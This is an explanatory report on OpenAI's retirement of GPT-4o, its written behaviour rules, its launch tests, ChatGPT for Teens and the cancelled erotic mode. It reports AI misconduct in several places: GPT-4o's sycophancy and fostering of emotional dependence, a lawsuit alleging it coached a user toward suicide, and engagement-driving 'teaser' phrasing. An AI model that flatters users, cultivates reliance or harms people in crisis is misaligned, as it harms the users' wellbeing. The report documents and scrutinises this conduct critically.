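In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to the memo that set the goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company had also declared a Code Orange that spring, about six months earlier, because ChatGPT was too sycophantic.

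In mid-October, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". At a livestreamed question session later that month, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman replied that some users loved the model, but that it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He promised that paying adults would keep it, at least for now, and said he hoped OpenAI would eventually build models that people liked more.

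At least one OpenAI employee objected to GPT-4o on safety grounds and wanted it withdrawn sooner. On 6 November a member of the technical staff, who posts as "roon", called the model "insufficiently aligned" and wrote that he hoped it "dies soon". He later deleted the post. The post does not show that he had any part in the decision.

OpenAI probably didn't need to keep GPT-4o to raise its daily use, even though the model's users were loyal. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users. Assuming, for illustration, that it had 400 million, the 5% goal meant adding 20 million. GPT-4o almost certainly had fewer than a million users left, and many of them would presumably stay with ChatGPT without it. OpenAI stood to gain far more daily users by making its newer models warmer than by keeping GPT-4o.

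### The retirement and its reasons

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 included improvements based on feedback from GPT-4o's users, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring old models, the company wrote, "allows us to focus on improving the models most people use today". The announcement didn't mention lawsuits or harm to users.

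People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials said in internal meetings they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. These people also said that staff expected some users to be upset, so they worked on how to announce the retirement respectfully. OpenAI says it consulted its council of outside well-being experts about how to support people attached to its models.

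The lawsuits are another possible reason for the retirement. Shortly before it took effect, a California judge consolidated 13 cases against OpenAI. They involved ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed another person. Jay Edelson, who represents some of the plaintiffs, said that OpenAI should have acted faster, and lawyers bringing the cases said their suits had pushed it to act. The lawyers have an interest in that account, and nobody from OpenAI has confirmed it.

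OpenAI still faced legal pressure to remove GPT-4o. Removing the model couldn't undo the company's liability for earlier conversations, but it would prevent new cases involving GPT-4o in ChatGPT. If OpenAI had kept selling access after Altman publicly acknowledged harm, plaintiffs could have used his words against it in any later case.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's simpler explanation. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini in the same announcement and with the same 15 days' notice, though none of them had drawn a comparable protest. A company that regularly retires old models would eventually have retired GPT-4o too.

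The two-week notice period for GPT-4o is harder to reconcile with Altman's promise. In May 2026 OpenAI announced the retirement of two more little-used models, giving users 30 days with GPT-4.5 and 90 with o3, so low use didn't require it to remove GPT-4o in two weeks. OpenAI may have hurried to end the risk, or it may have learned from the February protest to give more notice for later retirements.

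### What 0.1% leaves out

OpenAI's figure was a share of all ChatGPT users, but most of them couldn't choose GPT-4o. According to the Journal, the model was available only to people paying at least $20 a month, who had to select it from a sub-menu for each new chat. The share of those subscribers who used it is a better measure of demand.

That requires estimating how many subscribers were eligible. Four weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* reported more than 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. Some of the consumer subscribers were on ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States, below the $20 threshold. The Information reported internal forecasts that Go would grow about 36-fold during 2026, to 112 million subscribers, while the $20 Plus plan would shrink by 80%, to about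 9 million. These forecasts imply that Go had about 3 million subscribers and Plus about 45 million at the start of the year. The more expensive Pro plan had too few subscribers to change the estimate much.

It is also unclear how many people the 0.1% represents, because OpenAI didn't say whether it was counting daily or weekly users. Quiroz-Gutierrez assumed 100 million daily users in Fortune, which is probably too low, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries put the daily figure in the hundreds of millions. The middle row below again uses the illustrative figure of 400 million.

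| Users that OpenAI may have counted | People choosing GPT-4o each day | Share of 45 million Plus subscribers | Share if 9 million business users are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million a day | 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 400 million a day | 400,000 | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 900 million a week | 900,000 | 2.0% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o's share among people who could choose it was therefore probably about 1% to 2%, up to 20 times the published figure. These percentages are still somewhat too low, because not every subscriber opens ChatGPT every day, and someone who used GPT-4o only at weekends would be missing from most daily counts.

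OpenAI had also reduced use of GPT-4o by limiting it to paying subscribers, placing it in a sub-menu, and sending some emotional conversations to other models. The low figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people would have used GPT-4o if it had been as easy to reach as GPT-5.2. OpenAI's basic point still holds after the correction, because around 98% or more of eligible subscribers did not choose GPT-4o on a typical day.

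The revenue at risk was also modest. If 900,000 people each paid $20 a month and all cancelled, OpenAI would lose $18 million a month, or $216 million a year. On the lowest estimate in the table, it would lose $2 million a month.

### The case for keeping it and the case against

Some users say GPT-4o kept them alive. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April. He also credits it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. "Getting rid of it is evil," he said. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in Cambridge, England, said her AI persona, Jayce, had made her more confident, and she feared that removing the model could lead to suicides. *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a Heidelberg University blog article, quotes a neurodivergent user who valued "a space that adapts to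 your brain, not the other way around".

Families and support groups, by contrast, report harm from GPT-4o. In January 2026 the mother of a man who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had coached him towards it. The Human Line Project, a victim-support group, has compiled about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and says most involved GPT-4o. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, called the retirement overdue. Munmun De Choudhury, a professor at Georgia Tech who sits on OpenAI's well-being council, called the model "very sycophantic" and said it "kept a lot of people glued to it".

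Both sides can be right, because the same warmth may steady one person and encourage another's delusion. But neither set of cases shows how often GPT-4o helped or harmed people. It was the default model on the most popular chatbot for more than a year, so it would appear in most reported cases even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. Estrella also can't know whether another model would have talked him down.

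In October 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations, where many of the reported crises arose.

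*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the protesters' complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. The researchers ran 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness, five times on each of three OpenAI models, and an automated judge scored the replies out of 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, which is not a detectable difference. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). The largest gap came when the scripted user was a minor who disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection early in that conversation, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

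These results support OpenAI's claim that the newer models are safer in a crisis, but they are weaker evidence that users imagined the loss of warmth. The automated judge was the researchers' own tool, and it gave every model nearly full marks for empathy, so it may have missed differences that people notice. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller model than the GPT-5.2 that paying users were offered, and a ten-message script can't reproduce a relationship built over a year.

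### What OpenAI offered instead

OpenAI offered users settings in place of the model. Subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o could give the newer models a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. The company also promised fewer preachy or overly cautious replies.

These settings may give users a warmer tone without the same tendency to agree with everything they say, but they can't restore the character that users felt they knew. The Journal concluded that GPT-4o's appeal and its potential for harm both seemed to come from its ability to form emotional bonds by mirroring and encouraging people. If so, a setting that fully satisfied GPT-4o's admirers might bring back some of the danger.

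OpenAI had named GPT-5.1 as one of the two models shaped by feedback from GPT-4o's users, but retired it from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o. Users who had moved to GPT-5.1 had to switch models again.

According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could still use GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until 3 April, and developers could still reach it through the API, which lets other software use OpenAI's models. Some users set up their own copies through the API. But on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that had tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o. Wu reports that the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so it was older than the one ChatGPT users had been talking to.

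### After the retirement

The protest peaked around 13 February and then gradually declined, though it hadn't stopped by the end of March. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed one petition to save the model. Signers of another petition demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT-4o". This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

Many users described the retirement as a death. Sixth Tone reported on a Chinese user, known online as SkeweredKebab, who held a funeral for her "digital husband", GPT-4o, on the day OpenAI retired the model. She had meant to cancel her subscription, but before the retirement GPT-4o had asked her to think of its successor as their child, and she reluctantly subscribed to GPT-5.2.

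It isn't known how many others stayed. OpenAI reported at the end of February that subscriber growth had sped up since the start of the year, so any cancellations were too few to reverse that growth. Subscriber growth doesn't measure how the people who lost GPT-4o fared.

The closest evidence on the well-being of GPT-4o's users comes from *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued 30 occasions when companies changed or withdrew an AI that people used for companionship, including GPT-4o's withdrawal. For 19 of the 30, the study compared posts in related Reddit communities from the 90 days before the change with posts from the two weeks after it. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%. The odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11%, but that estimate was uncertain enough to include no change. Suicidal language increased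 more when a change cut off an existing relationship, and loneliness increased more when the company offered no help with the transition.

The averages don't give a separate result for GPT-4o, and automated classifiers of Reddit posts can't diagnose anyone. Still, the results give some support to Lampret's fear that the removal itself could hurt people. It is unknown whether the removal hurt more people than another year of GPT-4o would have. OpenAI could investigate by following its former GPT-4o users over time, since it knows who they were and which models they used next.

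## Written behaviour rules, and whether they stop a launch

OpenAI's written rules for its models, the Model Spec, already prohibited flattery when the company released the April 2025 update. Over the next sixteen months OpenAI added rules on emotional reliance, users' ties to other people, and teenagers. It also promised that a model's bad behaviour could block a launch. By August 2026 it was publishing test results that let outsiders judge, at least roughly, how much a bad score affects the decision to launch.

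### What OpenAI wrote, and when

OpenAI published the first version of the Spec in May 2024 and a major revision in February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented the revision mainly as a step towards customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom. OpenAI also released early results on how well its models followed the Spec, so it was already measuring compliance before the April update. However, none of its launch tests covered sycophancy.

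*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a long commentary on the February 2025 version of the Spec, describes a five-level chain of command in which the model should follow the higher of two conflicting instructions. In September 2025 OpenAI named the top level Root and placed it above its own system instructions and those of app developers and users. Nobody can switch off a Root rule during a conversation. This matters for companion features because a developer who builds a virtual girlfriend on an OpenAI model might otherwise instruct it to be jealous of the user's friends.

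| Revision | Relevant content | Events around it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Rule against flattery | Two months before the sycophantic GPT-4o update |
| 12 September 2025 | "No other objectives"; more guidance on the default personality | A month after the protests over GPT-4o's removal; Adam Raine's parents had sued in August |
| 27 October 2025 | "Respect real-world ties"; guidance on delusions and mania | Same day as OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of distress |
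| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer principles on relationships with teenagers | Same day as the launch of ChatGPT for Teens |

OpenAI's October 2025 section on real-world ties is a Root rule. It applies even when a user regards ChatGPT as a companion, and it discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. OpenAI illustrated it with examples about emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. In the same revision, it extended its self-harm guidance to delusions and mania, where the model should acknowledge a person's feelings without endorsing a false belief.

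The December principles set tighter limits for teenagers. The model should refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play with them and should not help them conceal harm. If a teenager seems at risk, it should encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult.

OpenAI doesn't attribute any of these revisions to a particular incident in its release notes. The September notes are mostly about models that act on a user's behalf. Lawsuits and press reports may plausibly have prompted the rules on reliance and teenagers, but the only evidence for this is the order of events.

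Companies did not always publish a rule before changing the model. OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, and published the matching rules 24 days later. Staff may have worked from an internal draft, but the published rules partly described changes the company had already made.

OpenAI has also reduced engagement-driving phrasing without announcing a new rule. On 16 March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant, released 13 days earlier, to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrases resemble the curiosity hook that kept people chatting longest in the goodbye experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. OpenAI described the change as an improvement in tone and did not say how it affected usage. Whatever review the model went through before its release had evidently not removed this phrasing.

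### What the rules leave to the company

On 4 August 2025, three days before it released GPT-5, OpenAI published a statement titled *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company said that its goal was not to hold people's attention, and that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users left having done what they came for. But it also said it tracked whether people returned each day, week or month, which it took as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful.

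Under the statement, therefore, return rate is still a goal but session length is not. A company that charges a flat monthly fee loses less revenue by giving up session length than by giving up return rate. The statement was also compatible with the October goal of increasing daily users by 5%.

That September, OpenAI added a "No other objectives" section to the Spec, instructing the model not to pursue aims of its own, including revenue for OpenAI. This is a useful limit on what a model does in a conversation, but it doesn't cover how the company chooses between models, so it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from picking HH, the April version that users returned to more often.

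Anthropic addresses engagement more directly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company wrote that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people go back to because they get something of value, not because they feel compelled to. The constitution allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for code but doesn't want to learn how to write it. Claude can also give emotional support while helping the person find other sources of it.

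Reflective endorsement is a better standard than return rate, but it is much harder to measure. A company would have to ask people about their habits, probably after some time away from the product. Anthropic gives up less by adopting such a rule than the maker of a companion app would, because it earns much of its revenue from businesses and programmers. The constitution describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, but it doesn't set a score at which the company would hold back a model.

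### How a rule becomes a decision

A written rule can stop a release only if the company can tell when a model breaks it and someone is prepared to act. After the April rollback, OpenAI conceded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and that it also needed strong tests to back them up.

To test for emotional reliance, for example, OpenAI first turns the general principle into a detailed safety policy. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that clinicians helped define what unhealthy attachment looks like and how ChatGPT should respond. Staff then assemble difficult conversations, have the model reply, and use another AI model to grade the replies against the policy.

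OpenAI introduced its test sets for emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. A system card is a report, published with a model, on the model's tests and known risks. The addendum compared the default model of 15 August with the one OpenAI had launched on 3 October, so it covered a model already in use. Later models could still go through the same tests before release.

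The next step is to set a threshold, which OpenAI does very differently for different risks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists, for each of the main biology tests, the score at which OpenAI starts to treat a model as a serious risk. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, for example, that score is 31%. GPT-6 Sol, a less capable relative of Astra, scored 50.6%, and OpenAI released it with the safeguards it applies to models at that level of risk.

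For emotional reliance and under-18 safety, OpenAI reports scores but gives no such number. It compares the new model with an earlier one and notes whether any difference is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would usually produce. A comparison can reveal a decline, but someone still has to decide how large a decline is acceptable. Comparing each model only with the last could also miss a large decline that builds up through several small ones, none of them significant on its own.

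OpenAI is also clearer about who decides on biological and cyber risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether they are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't describe an equivalent procedure in its account of the emotional-reliance tests. Senior managers presumably decide, but the public can't tell whether the head of a safety team could stop a launch over a bad result.

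OpenAI can set rules that hold up a release when it wants to. Earlier in 2026, systems were breached at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in what OpenAI calls the "Hugging Face incident". OpenAI then introduced tests that an Astra-based model had to pass before the company made it widely available to its own staff as a coding agent. Work that didn't comply with the new safeguards had to pause until it did.

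### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's May 2025 promise was less definite. The company said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and would "formally consider" problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, among others, as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

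The last part directly addresses what went wrong with HH. But a company can formally consider a problem and still release the model, so the promise leaves much to judgement. It is also hard to check from outside. If OpenAI delays a launch because a model has become too clingy, it has little reason to tell anyone, and the public sees only the models it releases.

One small case suggests that OpenAI became quicker to reverse a release. On 6 June 2025 it began rolling back a version of o4-mini, a reasoning model, that it had released less than a week before. OpenAI wanted the update to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. This time the company acted on its own data, without public ridicule prompting it. But it still reversed the update only after release, and it didn't say what content was flagged.

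### What the scores measure

Most of OpenAI's behaviour scores give the share of a model's replies that don't break the relevant policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI calls this share "not_unsafe" or, in later cards, the safe completion rate. A score of 0.95 means the grading model found a violation in 5% of the replies.

OpenAI chooses hard cases, including conversations that earlier models handled badly, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that 5% of ordinary conversations go wrong. The scores are better for comparing models on the same test than for estimating how many people come to harm.

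The company uses the same measure for spoken conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* reports that, on artificial prompts designed to provoke violations, the voice model GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91 for emotional reliance, against 0.72 for the Advanced Voice Mode model, which means the share of bad replies fell from 28% to 9%. This is a large improvement, but without a pass mark outsiders cannot tell whether 9% is acceptable.

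By August 2026 OpenAI was also testing mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance with simulated users who keep a conversation going and react to what the model writes. These tests come closer to how dependence develops. The score counts every reply in the conversation, so a high figure can hide a fairly common problem. Suppose that 99% of replies comply with the policy and that violations occur independently. In a conversation with 30 replies, the chance of at least one violation is:

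1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

At 99% compliance, about 25% of conversations would contain a bad reply, and at 97%, about 60% would. Bad replies probably cluster in the same conversations, which would lower both figures, but a two-point drop in compliance can still matter a lot to people who talk for hours.

### A decline that did not stop a release

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI updated ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, for paying users, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the new everyday model for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated self-harm conversations, but the company still released it.

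The company's reason was that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance when it tested the model on real users. It said it would keep monitoring after the launch and investigate why the two kinds of test gave conflicting results.

As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to an encouraging experiment on users than to a warning from another test. But the August experiment was better designed for the purpose, because it looked for harmful replies, whereas the April one measured whether users liked the model and came back to it. The August results may also differ simply because OpenAI runs its behaviour tests on hostile examples and without the additional safeguards that protect real users, and those safeguards may catch many of the bad replies.

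The experiment could also have missed a real increase, because few users discuss suicide in any given week. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a one-week experiment with 100,000 people in each group would include about 150 such users per group. Suppose the new model doubled the share of them who get a bad reply, from 4% to 8%. The count would rise from 6 people to 12, which gives a z of about 1.5, too low to count as detectable. The 4% and 8% rates are invented, and OpenAI may have run a much larger experiment. OpenAI didn't give the experiment's size in its explanation, so readers can't tell how reassuring the result is.

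Sol also did worse than its predecessor on gore and disallowed sexual content. For sexual content, OpenAI said it had an additional safeguard to keep graphic erotic material from reaching users. This is a reasonable defence if the safeguard works, because what users see is what matters. But it also means a lower score doesn't block a launch if staff believe something else will compensate.

The August card was the first to include separate tests for users under 18. OpenAI called the results strong and mentioned gains on sexual content and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. It also reported no statistically significant difference from the earlier models it had tested, so the gains could have been due to chance.

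### GPT-6

GPT-6's early results on the under-18 tests were good. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and activities. The other four categories were emotional reliance, sexual content, self-harm and gore. OpenAI attributed the gains to building the under-18 rules into the stage of training at which the model learns how to respond. It said this made protection more consistent when the system knows or predicts that a user is a minor.

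The next release is a harder test of the launch-blocking promise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card dated 7 October, covers updates to two less capable models in the family. GPT-6 Luna reportedly scored 0.904 on the under-18 test for sexual content, down from its predecessor's 0.984, and also declined on emotional reliance. Both declines were statistically significant, but OpenAI reportedly still released the model to free users.

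If those figures are right, the share of replies that broke the policy rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%. Chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a difference that large would be statistically significant in a test with only about 64 prompts per model. The October figures are less certain than the August result, which OpenAI described in its own words, but the decline would be more serious.

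OpenAI's usual defences would explain only part of this result. The prompts are deliberately hard, so the score of 0.904 doesn't show that Luna gave sexual replies to 9.6% of teenagers, or anything close to that. But both models presumably faced the same prompts, so their difficulty can't explain why the newer one did worse. Extra safeguards might catch some of the bad replies, but OpenAI ran its September under-18 tests with the protections for minors switched on. If it did the same in October, the 0.904 already includes at least some of their benefit.

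OpenAI may technically have kept its May 2025 promise, since it could have considered the decline and judged it tolerable. But this would be a decline in sexual safety for children, a much clearer failure than a tester's sense that a model feels "off". If that wasn't enough to stop the launch, the vaguer problems covered by the promise, such as personality, seem unlikely to stop one.

OpenAI has kept reporting these results. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra, again has a section on users under 18. Regular publication lets outsiders notice a decline, which they had no way to do in April 2025.

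### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. Tangermann (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure*, reports that OpenAI automatically moves users to this version if it estimates that they are under 18. The company promised stronger protection, features to promote healthy use and more controls for parents.

OpenAI's policies restrict several engagement-driving features. OpenAI trains its models to avoid romantic role-play with users it believes are minors, and not to present themselves to those users as a substitute for real relationships. ChatGPT also encourages teenagers to take a break after long use. The model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age, but OpenAI sets stricter limits for minors.

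OpenAI therefore restricted these features by age instead of withdrawing them for everyone. This preserved most of the product's appeal to adults and kept teenagers as users. It also addressed a criticism that families had made in court, although OpenAI presented the launch as being about safety and learning. The drawback is that the restrictions work only if OpenAI guesses users' ages correctly.

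Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and that the system identifies 90 of them but also flags 5% of adults. It would miss 10 minors and put 45 adults into the teen version, where they would make up a third of the accounts. Many of those adults would be paying customers who would complain. A company can reduce those complaints by flagging fewer people, but it will then miss more minors.

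Early tests found that even teenagers correctly placed in the teen version could get around some of the limits. Joshua Nelken-Zitser of Business Insider opened an account for a fictional 15-year-old and asked for an 800-word essay on *The Crucible*. ChatGPT refused, but after a little pushback it wrote a 608-word "model essay" and then a 776-word one that was about as detailed as the essay from the adult version. It also gave the fictional teenager and an adult effectively the same solution to a difficult algebra problem. A spokesperson replied that the product was only just rolling out.

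Common Sense Media published a broader test on 7 October, the same date as the GPT-6 Luna card. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the chatbot failed in five key areas. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney, who leads the group's AI programmes, says that OpenAI's announcements would lead parents to expect the chatbot to alert them if their child was in trouble, not to act like the child's friend, and to help with learning instead of doing the homework. On all three, he says, it "isn't actually acting that differently" from the previous version.

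Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter protection of children, so it has a reason to emphasise failures. But OpenAI's own results partly support Torney. Twelve days before the teen launch, the company reported no significant difference between GPT-5.6 and earlier models on its under-18 tests. OpenAI graded replies against its own policies, while Common Sense Media tested whether the whole product, including alerts to parents, did what a family would expect. OpenAI could therefore call its results strong even though Common Sense Media called the product unsafe.

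Neither test shows whether ChatGPT for Teens makes teenagers less reliant on a chatbot. To find out, OpenAI would have to track their chatbot use over several months, even if they moved to an adult account or another app.

### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October, four days before the Luna card, David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, explained in an essay in The Atlantic why he had left the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he had spent three and a half years there and worked on the reports for 12 launches. He argued that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He saw the company's main problem as its culture, which a new rule would not fix.

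Robinson objected in particular to what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face breach. A week later, he again called the culture broken in an NPR interview with Simon (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

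OpenAI had defended the same approach after the April rollback, writing that its tests would sometimes lag behind what it learned in practice and that real-world use helped it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone. This argument is sensible for problems that nobody can foresee, but it is a much weaker reason to release a model after a test has already found a problem, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

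OpenAI replied to Robinson that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. The new under-18 tests and the blocking checks on Astra support that reply, but they don't address his complaint about the pace of launches. Robinson was well placed to see how test results affected those launches, though someone who resigns in protest may remember the disagreements better than the times the company listened. His best-known example was a security breach, and he left before OpenAI published the October scores, so his account can't show why the company released Luna.

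## The cancelled erotic mode of ChatGPT

OpenAI announced an erotic mode for ChatGPT in October 2025. The mode would have ended a ban on adult content that the company had imposed in 2021 after months of argument among its staff. OpenAI delayed the mode twice, then put it on indefinite hold in March 2026 before any customer could use it. Advisers, employees and investors had all objected, and OpenAI was closing other projects at the same time. Later that year, by contrast, the company released GPT-5.6 Sol despite a poor result on a self-harm test.

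### The 2021 ban

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, developers could build apps on OpenAI's language model, and one of those apps was the companion app Replika. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexually charged exchanges were common. Use of Replika grew rapidly during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to look at it more closely.

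Replika then started charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, recalled distraught users writing on forums that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies". His colleague Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how OpenAI's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The model, which OpenAI had not trained to provide therapy, sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance.

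Staff argued about this in memos and on Slack. Krueger and some others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while their opponents thought adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. Much of the disagreement depends on whether erotic chat is more like a book or a relationship. The opponents had a serious argument, since adults can buy erotic novels without proving their mental health, and a ban takes something away from every user to protect a few. But a novel doesn't answer its reader or charge for the next message, and Krueger later said that training chatbots "to engage with people and keep them coming back" was itself a risk.

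OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for "adult content". (Replika removed erotic role-play from its own app two years later.)

Adler has described a second reason for the ban in a New York Times essay, republished as DT Next's *Moral hazard*. In the spring of 2021, when he led product safety, his team found that a prominent customer's text-based role-playing game was producing sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abductions. Both players and the AI started these fantasies. One analysis classified more than 30% of players' conversations as "explicitly lewd".

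Adler says he and his colleagues were worried about how intensely users became attached to chatbots, not about erotica itself. They lacked the tools to manage erotic use safely, so they decided it would have to wait. The game's problem was scenes involving children, which a good filter could in principle remove. Such a filter wouldn't prevent the attachment seen with Replika, because people can become attached through entirely legal conversations. OpenAI faced both problems again when it tried to lift the ban.

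Krueger says some of the later harm to ChatGPT users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She and Adler have both left OpenAI and criticise it publicly, and people easily remember old warnings as clearer than they were. But the company changed its policy at the time, so somebody with authority must have found the warnings persuasive.

### The announcement and the delays

In August 2025, Sam Altman still cited ChatGPT's lack of an erotic feature as an example of restraint. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT*, he told the podcaster Cleo Abram that OpenAI had not "put a sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT yet. He said doing so could increase use but would go against the company's policies.

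Two months later he changed course. On 14 October he wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less enjoyable for many users without such problems. In the same post he promised a version of ChatGPT that behaved more like GPT-4o and, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*, "erotica for verified adults" starting in December. When people criticised the plan, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). Adler uses almost the same phrase to explain the ban, so the two men disagreed less about morality than about whether OpenAI had the risks under control.

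The Wall Street Journal later reported that Altman had also suggested erotic content would boost growth and revenue. OpenAI was under strong competitive pressure that month, and Nick Turley was asking staff to increase daily use. Altman's public argument about adult freedom may have been sincere, but it also supported a feature he expected to bring people back.

Altman had not warned his staff before posting that erotica was coming to ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Only hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose eight members came from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising the company and asking questions, and adds,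 "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." OpenAI said it would ask the council how erotica might affect users' well-being, but by then Altman had already announced the feature.

OpenAI then revised the plan three times, and each time it gave a different reason.

| Date | Plan | Main reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | Launch in December | Mental health risks reduced; adults should be treated as adults |
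| December 2025 | Launch by the end of March 2026 | Age prediction needed more work |
| Early March 2026 | Launch later, with no date | Other work mattered to more users |
| 26 March 2026 | Indefinite hold | Long-term research needed; focus on core products |

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced the first delay at a press briefing (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*). In January OpenAI began rolling out its age-prediction system globally and briefed the council on the erotic mode. The members unanimously opposed it, arguing that AI-generated erotica could make users unhealthily dependent and that minors would find ways around the protections. One member, referring to ChatGPT users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had told the council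 that it planned to go ahead anyway.

Work on the feature continued, and in February Android Authority found evidence of an unreleased setting called "Naughty chats". OpenAI postponed the launch again in early March. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*, a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on improving intelligence, personality and personalisation. The spokesperson added that OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, but that getting the experience right would take more time.

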